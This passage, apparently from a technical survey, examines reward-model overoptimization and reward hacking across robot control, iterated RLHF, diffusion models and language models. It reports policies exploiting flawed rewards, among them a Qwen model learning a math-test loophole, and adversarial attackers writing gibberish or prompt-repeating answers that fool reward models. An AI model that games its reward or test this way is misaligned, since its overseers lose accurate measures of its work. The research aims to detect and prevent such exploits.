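In each round, 1,024 simulated robots take 128 steps each, which yields 131,072 transitions. REPPO calculates the critic's targets once, updates the actor and critic 512 times, and then discards the data. A run of 50 million steps has about 380 rounds. REPPO uses each transition eight times, while TD3 uses each one about 100 times on average.

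The targets combine observed rewards over many steps. Leaving out the entropy bonus and the ends of episodes, REPPO calculates them backwards from the last step:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma\big[\lambda G_{t+1}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],\qquad \lambda=0.95.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the critic's estimate for the next state has about 5% weight in this target, compared with 99% in a one-step target. If the critic overrates every state by the same amount, a perfect refit removes about 17% of the excess, compared with 1% for a one-step target. REPPO also keeps the targets fixed during the 512 updates, so new critic errors cannot affect them until the next round.

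The actor's update depends on the KL divergence of the new policy from the one that collected the data. At states where this divergence is below 0.1, the update follows the critic's gradient, with an entropy bonus. Where it is higher, the update pulls the policy back without using the critic. For a Gaussian policy of fixed width $s$, this lets the mean move by about $0.45s$ in each round. At that distance, the old and new action distributions still overlap by 82%, so the critic has data on many of the actions that the new policy is likely to take. The next round then collects data with the new policy. Over 380 rounds, the mean could move by about $170s$ in total.

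The right limit also depends on the task. Voelcker and colleagues had to reduce it to 0.01 for humanoid robots in another simulator. Because the permitted move is proportional to $s$, a policy that loses its randomness can hardly move, which is why REPPO adjusts the entropy bonus and the KL penalty together.

The critic assigns probabilities to 151 values between the lowest and highest possible returns, and its estimate is the average of those values weighted by probability. The estimate therefore cannot exceed the highest possible return, which rules out the runaway growth that Hussing and colleagues saw. False peaks can still occur below that limit.

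Voelcker and colleagues tested REPPO with the same settings on 23 tasks from a suite of mostly locomotion problems and on 8 manipulation tasks. On the first suite, REPPO had significantly higher returns than PPO after 50 million steps, and about 33% higher returns for similar computing time. It did about as well as FastTD3, a recent version of TD3 that stored over 10 million transitions. When FastTD3 could store only 32,768, its performance fell sharply. On the manipulation tasks, REPPO's median result was better than PPO's, but the average success rates were too uncertain for a clear ranking.

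They also measured reliability, counting a run as reliable if its performance passed a threshold of 0.9 and never fell below it again. By the end of training, about four in five REPPO runs were reliable. The share for PPO was roughly 40 percentage points lower, even though PPO's score-function gradient does not follow the slope of a learned critic.

The appendix reports what happened when Voelcker and colleagues removed individual components.

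| Component removed | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| KL limit | Fell below PPO |
| Critic's prediction over 151 values | Clearly worse, with large and small batches |
| Normalization inside the critic | Slightly worse, more so with small batches |
| Extra task of predicting the critic's next internal features | Mixed across tasks, more harmful with small batches |

The KL limit was the only component whose removal made REPPO worse than PPO. This fits the straight-line example, where a critic that is accurate near the current action still misleads an actor that moves too far. In another test, REPPO's average performance fell steadily as each round collected less data. Without pessimism, the method seems to need enough fresh returns to keep the critic accurate.

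These results are better evidence about stability than about exploitation. The returns come from the simulator, so an actor that stayed on one of the critic's false peaks would score badly. The reliable runs must therefore have avoided or corrected any serious exploits. But the experiments did not compare the critic's estimates with the returns, so they cannot show how often the actor found a false peak during training. They also do not show why training failed without the KL limit. The actor may have moved toward actions the critic overrated, or large updates may have made the critic's estimates too high for some actions and too low for others. An attack on REPPO's critic, like the one in *MAD-TD*, would help to distinguish these explanations.

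### When the return itself is wrong

Refitting corrects the critic only if the returns measure the true reward. In the example with four actions, suppose the returns come from a reward model that gives B a score of 12, although people would consider it worthless. Suppose the critic initially underrates B at 3, so the actor prefers A. If the robot tries B once by chance, refitting raises the estimate halfway to 12, which is 7.5, and the actor moves from A to B and stays there. Refitting has made the critic more accurate about the reward model, which removed the error that had kept the actor from exploiting it.

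REPPO's multi-step returns and small updates would help the actor exploit the reward model more reliably, because the critic would predict the model's faulty scores more accurately.

Some errors in the returns don't create an exploit. On three robot tasks, Gao and colleagues added noise to one in every 50 rewards. The noise had a mean of 1, so it raised the average reward by 0.02 per step regardless of the action. With $\gamma=0.99$, this adds 2 to every estimate without changing which action looks best. CWAC's value errors rose significantly, but its performance hardly changed. SAC did worse with the noise on two tasks and better on the third. A reward model that systematically overrates particular outputs is more dangerous because it changes the slope that the actor follows.

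## Reward models refitted to new judgements

A simulator computes returns automatically, but showing that a reward model overrates an output usually takes human judgement. Developers therefore ask people to judge the policy's outputs and refit the reward model to their answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that judgements from early in training are not enough. They trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots without using the game scores or programmed rewards. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices and trained the policy to maximize the model's output.

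Christiano and colleagues normally collected new judgements throughout training. When they used only early ones, some policies behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from an unskilled player, so the reward model probably learned from them that missing the ball is bad but learned little about how to win a point.

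These early experiments used networks that were tiny by current standards. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added expert demonstrations and trained on nine games, but still found reward hacking. Researchers then applied the approach to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced repeated rounds of judgement and refitting in 2022 because their reward model had too little data on high-scoring answers. Many developers now use repeated rounds.

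Neither Atari study used the reward model's gradient. Christiano and colleagues used score-function methods, and Ibarz and colleagues used a method that estimates the value of each action in a fixed set.

### One round of refitting

In a typical round, developers train the policy against the current reward model and sample outputs from the policy. People compare these outputs in pairs, and developers refit the reward model to the comparisons. They then continue training the same policy or restart from an earlier one.

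The critic's correction loop works similarly but gets far more data. Each round of the robot-control method REPPO collects 131,072 transitions, each with a reward. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 131,072 comparisons would take them about 146 hours. Their experiments used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Because human labels take so long to collect, the policy makes many more updates between refits of the reward model and can move far from the outputs that people have judged.

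A small sample can also miss a rare exploit. If people judge 2,000 outputs in a round, an exploit that occurs in 1 in 1,000 of the policy's outputs has an 86% chance of appearing at least once. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 18%.

The effect of new labels also depends on how the reward model is refitted. In the first section's example, a reward model fitted to outputs between 0 and 1 sent the policy to 10, far past the best output at 1. Suppose people now judge outputs between 9 and 10, where the true reward is $2-x$. A straight line fitted only to these new labels predicts a reward of 2 at $x=0$, so the policy returns to 0. Labels collected there restore the original line and send the policy back to 10, and this cycle repeats forever even though each reward model is correct about the latest outputs.

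A reward model that is fitted to all the labels and can curve will slope downwards between its two groups of data. The policy then stops at 1, so refitting has blocked the exploit. A straight line fitted to all the labels slopes downwards everywhere, so the policy ends at 0 and never reaches the best output.

Refitting the reward model to new judgements can remove an exploit if the policy produces it often enough for people to see it, they recognize it as bad, and the reward model can learn the correction without forgetting earlier ones. Exploits remain if the policy has not yet produced them, if it produces them too rarely for people to see, or if the people judging them also mistake them for good outputs.

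### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues measured how much refitting helps language models. In place of human judgements, they used the score from a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained on had 70 million.

In each of four rounds, the policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model from the same starting network. They optimized the policy for 6,000 steps using PPO, which is a score-function method, with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most configurations eight times.

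In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive true reward even at large distances. The gap between the optimized score and the true reward also narrowed from round to round.

Keeping all earlier comparisons worked best, though some of the advantage may come from having more data. By the fourth round, this approach used 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives used only the newest 1,000 or a mixed sample of constant size. But reward models trained on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which had just as many, so judging the outputs of a trained policy evidently helped in itself.

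Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their weights gave no clear benefit over using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the data.

The choice of starting policy made a large difference. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable, although it discards whatever the policy has learned. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though it was training on newer reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of randomness during the long training. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights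 led to steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every configuration. Four rounds are too few to show whether further refitting would remove it, and Wolf and colleagues explain why theory doesn't guarantee that it would. They call a reward model performatively stable if training a policy on it and then refitting it to that policy's outputs produces the same reward model. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge to such a model if the fitting loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes a small enough change in the policy's outputs.

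That last condition often fails. The earlier exploit has a reference probability of one in a billion. With a KL penalty of $b=0.145$, its share of the optimal policy's outputs rises from 1% to 99% if refitting raises its score advantage from 2.3 to 3.7. Even a stable reward model can be wrong about outputs that the policy never produces, so the policy may miss better outputs.

### When refitting reinforces an error

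Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the loop can also make errors worse, because the policy determines what data the reward model learns from next. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the weights of the reward model fitted to that policy's outputs, the full gradient of the policy's objective is

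$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

Ordinary training follows only $\partial J/\partial\theta$, as if the reward model were fixed. The remaining term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, measures how a change in the policy alters the refitted reward model and therefore the policy's later score. With accurate labels, this term discourages exploits, because an overrated output loses its high score once someone judges it. Without the term, the policy moves to an overrated output, refitting corrects the error, and the policy moves to another overrated output.

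Their simplest experiment shows how refitting can also strengthen an error. Each output consists of 50 numbers, but only three contribute to the true reward. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50, starting with small random weights on the useless ones. After each policy update, it receives one label $U$ for the current output $y$ and changes its weights by

$$\Delta w=2\eta\,(U-w\cdot y)\,y,$$

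apart from a slight decay. Suppose the output has a 2 in a useful position and a 0.2 in a useless one, with weights of 1 and 0.1. The predicted reward is 2.02. If the label is 10, an update with $\eta=0.005$ raises the weights to about 1.16 and 0.116. The useless number's weight has grown because it happened to accompany a useful one, so the policy now has more reason to increase it.

In the full simulation, the useless numbers grew and the true reward fell. The policy in this experiment is the output itself, which follows the gradient of its score, so the setting closely resembles pathwise training.

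Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure alignment collapse. In another experiment, the reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 labels. The policy first approached the best output, then drifted away. With 256 units per layer, the collapse largely disappeared. Storing 500 labels instead of one did not reliably prevent it, but when every label was kept, the policy came close to the optimum even with the small network. These results support Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep old data and suggest that alignment collapse is mainly a risk for reward models that are too simple or that forget earlier labels.

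The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), restores an approximation of the missing term. If the reward model takes one small gradient step on an output's label, its score for that output changes in proportion to

$$-\big(\hat Q(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\hat Q(y)\big\|^2.$$

FPO adds a multiple of this expected change to the score, which penalizes overrated outputs and favours underrated ones. In both simulations, it brought the policy close to the optimum. But this variant needs the true reward $U$ during policy training, which ordinary training lacks. A second variant, lookahead FPO, estimates the correction from the difference between the reward model's last two versions.

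Gauthier and colleagues also tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The policy generated eight short answers to each of 500 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest score. Like score-function training, this doesn't require the reward model's gradient with respect to the output. A frozen copy of Llama supplied the labels by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answers.

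A larger language model then judged the trained policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness. Excluding ties, FPO with access to the labels beat standard training in 63.2% of comparisons, and lookahead FPO in 54.6%. The 54.6% is the fairer measure of what foresight adds, because the version with labels used them for all eight candidates, while standard training used only one comparison per prompt. Neither result shows that standard training had collapsed. The labels also rewarded probable text rather than the truthfulness measured in the final test.

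FPO also depends on accurate labels. If an output fools the people judging it, $U$ is too high and the correction favours that output.

### Searching for exploits in advance

Developers can also look for exploits before ordinary training finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* introduces Adv-RM, which trains a separate language model to attack a reward model $\hat Q_1$. The attacker maximizes

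$$\hat Q_1(y)-\lambda\,\hat Q_2(y),$$

where $\hat Q_2$ is another reward model and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. This applies only to answers that $\hat Q_1$ scores above the average ordinary answer to the same prompt. All other answers incur a large penalty. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target reward model rates highly and the other one rates very low.

Adv-RM keeps the answers on which the two models disagree most and pairs each with an ordinary answer, which it labels as better. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

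The attacks succeeded even on large reward models. Human judges preferred the ordinary answer in all the sampled attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% of those on a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% of those on a 340-billion-parameter model. The smallest of the three overrated answers that merely repeated the prompt, the middle one overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest overrated answers with missing punctuation.

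Ordinary overoptimization led to far fewer exploits. Policies trained for three times the duration that gave the best performance fooled the same reward models in only 18% to 24% of the sampled cases. In a simulated setting, such policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. A reward model can have severe exploits that a policy trained in the usual way rarely finds.

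When ordinary training used a reward model improved by Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the simulated setting, its best true reward improved only slightly. Adv-RM blocked the exploits that its own attacker could find, but the measured benefit for the policy trained afterwards was mostly that its decline came later. Both the attacker and this policy used score-function training.

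Adversarial training of image classifiers follows the same basic plan. Mądry and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier's weights $w$ to solve

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(w,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attack searches for the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to each training image, and the classifier is then trained to give the altered image its original label. The distance limit $S$ keeps that label correct. Adv-RM has no such limit, so it uses a low score from the other reward model as evidence that an answer is bad. Adv-RM therefore misses answers that both reward models overrate. When the other model wrongly gives a good answer a low score, Adv-RM trains the new reward model to reject that answer.

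The lack of a distance limit also makes it harder to measure whether refitting has worked. For a classifier, researchers can report accuracy against a strong attack within $S$. A failed attack on a reward model is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have searched only a small part of all possible text. But a distance limit would have excluded most of these exploits. Attacks that replaced words with synonyms, a rough textual equivalent of small pixel changes, fooled the three large reward models in only 13% to 20% of cases.

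Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacker's answers were too similar to one another. Two rounds of Adv-RM also required 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

### Refitting during pathwise training

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, designed a refitting loop for image generators and for models that generate molecules or proteins. Judging a molecule may require a laboratory experiment, so each label has to be as informative as possible. In every round, their method, SEIKO, samples outputs, obtains their true rewards and refits a reward model $\hat Q$ together with an estimate $g$ of its uncertainty. It then trains the generator without new labels, by maximizing

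$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[\hat Q(x)+g(x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k-1}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model and $\pi_{k-1}$ is the generator from the previous round. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) contrasts this separation with online PPO, which uses the true feedback directly in its policy updates.

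SEIKO adds the uncertainty, whereas pessimistic critics subtract it. This deliberately sends the generator to outputs that the reward model may overrate. If $g$ is always at least as large as the reward model's error, then

$$0\ \le\ \hat Q(x)+g(x)-R(x)\ \le\ 2g(x).$$

An output with a high combined score is therefore good or uncertain. If it is uncertain, labelling it gives the reward model new information, and $g$ should shrink. The bonus also leads the generator to produce outputs that the reward model underrates. Without exploration, the loop may never correct those low scores. Uehara and colleagues assume that $g$ covers the error only for realistic outputs, so the KL penalties have to keep the generator away from unrealistic ones.

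Kang and colleagues compared SEIKO with SQDF, their pathwise method with a KL penalty at every denoising step. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using a small reward model on top of CLIP, a fixed image-recognition network. The LAION aesthetic predictor served as the oracle that supplied the labels, and neither method could use its gradient. Each method was allowed 15,360 scores over four rounds (1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and then 8,192). Kang and colleagues estimated uncertainty in two ways. "Bootstrap" compares several reward models trained on resampled data, and "UCB" calculates a bonus from the network's last layer.

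The table also includes PPO with a KL penalty, trained directly on the oracle's scores. ImageReward, another learned model, measures how well the pictures match their prompts. Results are averages over three runs.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
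| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

SEIKO-Bootstrap and SQDF-Bootstrap reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's pictures no longer matched their prompts. Both methods refitted their reward models to the same number of labels, so refitting alone can't explain the difference. SQDF used a KL coefficient of 1, compared with 0.01 for SEIKO, and gave less weight to rewards at early denoising steps. It also made 20 updates per round, compared with SEIKO's 5, so its pictures did not match their prompts better because it trained less.

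### Errors in the source of the labels

The aesthetic scores in the table come from the oracle. If SEIKO had mainly exploited errors in its own reward model, the oracle would have given its pictures low scores. They scored 7.80, so refitting largely prevented this, but the pictures did not show what the prompts asked for. The oracle was itself a learned model that rated such pictures highly, and refitting trained SEIKO's reward model to do the same. More labels from this oracle would have made the reward model match it more closely without correcting the oracle's flaws.

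The PPO results also support this, since PPO had no fitted reward model to exploit, yet its ImageReward also fell to an average of −1.35, although this varied widely between runs. The experiment may make refitting look easier than it usually is, because the LAION predictor is a small network on CLIP features, and a reward model of the same kind can copy it more easily than it could learn human taste.

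Human judges make mistakes too, but random ones do relatively little harm. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their reward model predicted that a person would prefer clip A to clip B with probability

$$0.9\,\sigma\big(\hat Q(A)-\hat Q(B)\big)+0.05,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the total predicted reward for a clip. Random answers bring this probability closer to one half but never change which clip is more likely to win, so collecting more comparisons can compensate for them. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out in this way. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, left modelling such irrational judgements to future research.

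The Adv-RM experiments show that the choice of judge can matter a great deal. For the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, human judges preferred the ordinary answer in 83% of cases. The language model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 71% and Llama 405B in only 24%. A language model's preference counted only if it chose the same answer when the two were shown in either order, so some of the remaining cases may be inconsistent verdicts. Even so, a reward model refitted to Llama 405B's judgements would keep many exploits that human judges would have caught.

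## Limits on what the generator can produce

An exploit does no harm if the generator can't produce it, even if every judge would miss it. An attacker can set each pixel of an image separately, and so can exploit any direction in which the evaluator errs. Training can change a generator's image only by changing weights that also produce its other images. The generator may therefore be unable to produce images that exploit some of the evaluator's errors, however long training runs.

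### The reachable part of the gradient

In the first section's notation, a small update of size $\eta$ moves one output by $\eta AA^\top g$, where $g$ is the evaluator's gradient at the output and the Jacobian $A$ holds the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is $A^\top g$, so the score changes by

$$\Delta\hat Q=\eta\,|A^\top g|^2.$$

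We can split $g$ into a part that small weight changes can produce and a part perpendicular to everything they can produce. $A^\top$ maps the perpendicular part to zero, so only the first part affects training.

For example, suppose the output has 1,000 dimensions and the generator can move it only in 10 perpendicular directions, equally easily in each. The evaluator's error has a gradient of length 1. If that gradient points in a random direction, on average 1% of its squared length lies within the 10 directions, so the reachable part has a length of about 0.1. An attacker who moves the output by 0.5 can raise the error by 0.5, while the generator can raise it by only about 0.05 over the same distance. If the gradient lies entirely within the 10 directions, the generator does as well as the attacker.

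In the random case, a generator without a distance limit can still match the attacker's gain by moving ten times as far, which takes about 100 times as many updates. If the evaluator's error keeps growing linearly over that distance, the restriction only delays the exploit.

But the restriction also changes how much a step raises the true reward relative to the error. Suppose the true reward also has a gradient of length 1, perpendicular to the error gradient and within the 10 directions. An unrestricted step raises the true reward and the error equally, while the generator's step raises the true reward 100 times as much as the error. If instead the error gradient lies within the 10 directions and the true reward's gradient points in a random direction, the generator's step raises the error 100 times as much as the true reward. Protection therefore depends on which directions the generator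 can reach, as well as how many.

Most image generators have such a restriction even before developers add one. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Clark and colleagues fine-tuned with DRaFT, produces 16,384 numbers that a separate decoder turns into the 786,432 values of a 512-by-512 colour image. DRaFT leaves the decoder unchanged, so small changes to those numbers can move an image in at most about 2% of the independent directions in which it could vary. This may help explain why DRaFT's exploits were visible textures and compositions instead of faint pixel noise, but it didn't prevent them, because the decoder could produce those textures.

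### Weights that serve every input

Training averages the weight gradients from many inputs. With $N$ inputs, output $j$ moves by

$$\Delta x_j=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_jA_i^\top g_i.$$

If each output had its own weights, the terms with $i\ne j$ would vanish. Each output would still reach the same exploit, but $N$ times more slowly. At the other extreme, if the generator could only add one common shift to every output, that shift would follow the average of all the gradients. Errors peculiar to single inputs would then cancel, and only errors shared across inputs would remain.

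Attackers have worked under this second restriction. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues described a method for finding a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Each pattern could change a pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. The patterns changed the answers of six ImageNet classifiers on 78% to 94% of images that had not been used to build the patterns.

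They also found that the directions in which different images were easiest to misclassify lay mostly in a small subspace. Adding a random pattern drawn from 100 of its directions changed the answer for about 38% of images, while an equally large random pattern from the full space changed it for about 10%. These classifiers' errors were therefore closer to the aligned case in the example than to the random one.

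In *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), Baluja and Fischer gave the attacker more freedom by training a network to turn any image into an adversarial version in one pass. The change could depend on the image even though the network used the same weights for every image. For some target classes and network designs, the networks fooled a leading ImageNet classifier on most images, but success varied with both. DRaFT's generator, which produced cat-like textures, is a more recent example of a network trained to fool a classifier.

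Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, calculated what a common shift loses compared with a separate shift for each input. Their calculation concerns the random noise that an image generator starts from, but the same algebra applies to outputs. If the score is approximately linear and a shift $\mu$ costs $\alpha|\mu|^2/2$, the best separate shift is $g/\alpha$ and the best common shift is $\mathbb E[g]/\alpha$. The difference in the objective is

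$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\Big(\mathbb E|g|^2-|\mathbb E[g]|^2\Big),$$

which is zero only if every input has the same gradient. Suppose all the gradients have the same length and those of two random inputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.1. The common shift then achieves 10% of the gain from separate shifts. With a fixed distance limit in place of the penalty, it achieves about 32%. Universal perturbations can therefore succeed often even when the error directions of different images agree only weakly.

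Kim and colleagues compared a network that chose a correction for each noise sample with one that saw only the prompt. The reward for the prompt-only network rose a little and then levelled off, while the reward for the other network kept rising. Shared weights are therefore a much weaker restriction when the network can see which input it is changing.

Because the generator uses the same weights for every input, training can also change its output on inputs it never trained on, and a broad exploit can spread this way. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on 45 animal prompts with HPSv2, and it applied the style it had learned to other subjects. A larger model trained on several rewards sometimes added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

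### Limits on the number of parameters

LoRA adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a 1,280-by-1,280 matrix, a rank of 8 leaves 20,480 trainable numbers instead of about 1.6 million. Clark and colleagues used rank 8 in their small-scale experiments, including the one in which training on the aesthetic predictor led the generator to produce near copies of one picture. The experiment with cat-like textures also used rank 8.

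A low rank limits how complicated the change to the weights can be, but a harmful change can be simple. For example, making every image look alike takes less information than improving each one differently. At each position in a layer, a rank-8 update adds a combination of 8 fixed directions, but the combination depends on the features at that position, later layers transform the result, and the update acts at all 50 denoising steps. So 8 directions in one layer don't translate into 8 possible changes to the finished image.

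Some exploits require skill, and a small network can make these harder to produce. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulation in which a policy controlled a car merging onto a highway. The reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true goal was a short average journey. Policies with small networks merged the car, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the merging car stuck.

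Pan and colleagues called such sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions. Below the threshold, a policy isn't capable enough to use the exploit. However, a developer can't predict the threshold from smaller policies, because those policies' true reward may still be improving. These experiments also used hand-written rewards, whereas the rank-8 collapse suggests that exploiting a learned image evaluator can take very little capacity.

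### Trusted directions and distance from the original weights

Developers can also choose the directions in which the weights may change. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train a model briefly on clean supervised examples. For each weight matrix, they take the $K$ main output directions of the resulting change and collect them in a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient $G$ with

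$$G'=U\Lambda U^\top G,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix that gives more weight to the directions in which the clean training changed the model most.

They tested this on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving them. The reward came from this flawed test, not a learned evaluator. With ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps as the model learned the loophole. With $K=1$, it did not reach that level within 400 steps. With $K=5$ or $K=10$, the model had not adopted the loophole after 200 steps.

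The table shows the true reward, measured with the loophole removed. "Gradient regularization" is Ackermann and colleagues' method for steering training toward flatter regions.

| Training | Highest | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
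| Trusted directions, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the restriction "delays shortcut exploitation", and the method gives little reason to expect more, because it limits only the output side of each matrix. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs, even $K=1$ leaves 2,048 free numbers, and the model has many such matrices. If some combination of these changes can produce the loophole behaviour, the exploit remains possible.

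Still, the true reward at two epochs hardly fell from its peak, whereas ordinary training had collapsed completely. The choice of directions probably matters more than their number, because the clean examples provide information about the true task that the flawed reward lacks. Deng and colleagues did not compare the trusted directions with an equal number of random ones, which would have shown whether the choice or the number explains the result.

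A softer restriction penalizes the distance from the original weights. Luo and colleagues use this in R0, a method that later versions of their paper call Reward-Instruct. It trains a generator to make images in four steps by maximizing several rewards, with the penalty

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\|W_\theta-W_0\|^2,$$

where $W_\theta$ are the current weights and $W_0$ the pretrained ones. The Jacobian again determines the effect. Suppose an error has slope $w$ at the output and the penalty has strength $\lambda$. To a first approximation, the optimal shift in the output is

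$$\Delta x=\frac{1}{2\lambda}AA^\top w.$$

A penalty on weight changes limits how far a reachable exploit can go but doesn't block it. It also protects some output directions less than others. If a unit change in the weights can move the output by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, the same error slope moves the output 10,000 times as far in the first direction. A KL penalty measures the change in the policy's outputs, so it doesn't depend in this way on how the network uses its weights.

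In Luo and colleagues' sample images, removing the weight penalty could ruin the generator even when it was trained on several rewards at once. With the penalty but only one explicit reward, the images were still oversaturated. The full method, R0, had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 33.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 29.1 for the original model. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Two earlier methods that restrained the generator with a distillation loss scored 52.0 and 55.5. R0 also differs from them in its rewards and sampling, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the weight penalty.

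DRaFT had a weak version of the same restraint. Its optimizer used weight decay, which with LoRA pulls the model back toward the pretrained weights. At the small-scale settings, each step shrank the LoRA matrices by 0.004%, or about 8% over 2,000 steps, far too little to prevent the collapse. Shrinking the LoRA weights after training can have a much larger effect.

### Learning only the noise

Freezing the whole generator fixes which images it can produce, which none of these restrictions on the weights does. If a generator $G$ turns starting noise $z$ into an image without adding further noise, a developer can leave $G$ unchanged and train a second network to choose $z$, so that every result is an image the original generator could have made from some noise.

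With a KL penalty of strength $b$, the best noise distribution is

$$q^*(z)\ \propto\ q_0(z)\,e^{\hat Q(G(z))/b},$$

where $q_0$ is the usual normal distribution. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, show that noise drawn from $q^*$ gives exactly the output distribution that is optimal for KL-penalized fine-tuning of the whole generator. Multiplying the probability of each noise sample by $e^{\hat Q/b}$ does the same to the image it produces.

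So if both penalties were exact and both training runs reached their optimum, freezing the generator would make no difference. The one-in-a-billion exploit from the earlier example would still dominate the outputs at $b=0.1$, because freezing blocks only outputs that the generator never produces, and the frozen generator can produce this one.

In practice, the KL divergence between two few-step image generators is very hard to calculate, while a penalty on the noise is simple. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, train a network $f$ to add a correction to each noise sample by minimizing

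$$\tfrac12|f(z)|^2-\hat Q\big(G(z+f(z))\big).$$

This is pathwise training, because the evaluator's gradient passes back through the frozen generator to $f$. The squared length approximates the KL divergence between the new and old noise distributions. The divergence between the resulting image distributions can't be larger, because applying the same generator to both noise distributions can't make them easier to tell apart.

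The approximation requires $f$ to change slowly with its input. If two nearby noise samples get corrections that differ by at most 10% of the distance between them, the error per noise dimension is at most 0.0054 nats. SANA-Sprint, one of the generators in the experiments, has 32,768 noise dimensions, so the total error could still be as large as 176 nats.

Eyring and colleagues trained on a mix of four evaluators and tested SANA-Sprint on GenEval, which checks whether images match the objects, counts, colours and positions named in the prompt. The learned-noise version was trained only on one-step generation.

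| Denoising steps | Original model | Direct LoRA fine-tuning | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Direct fine-tuning raised the rewards it trained on but made the outputs follow the prompt less closely, and this worsened with more training steps. Learned noise improved the score at every setting. The learned-noise method both adds a penalty and freezes the generator, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

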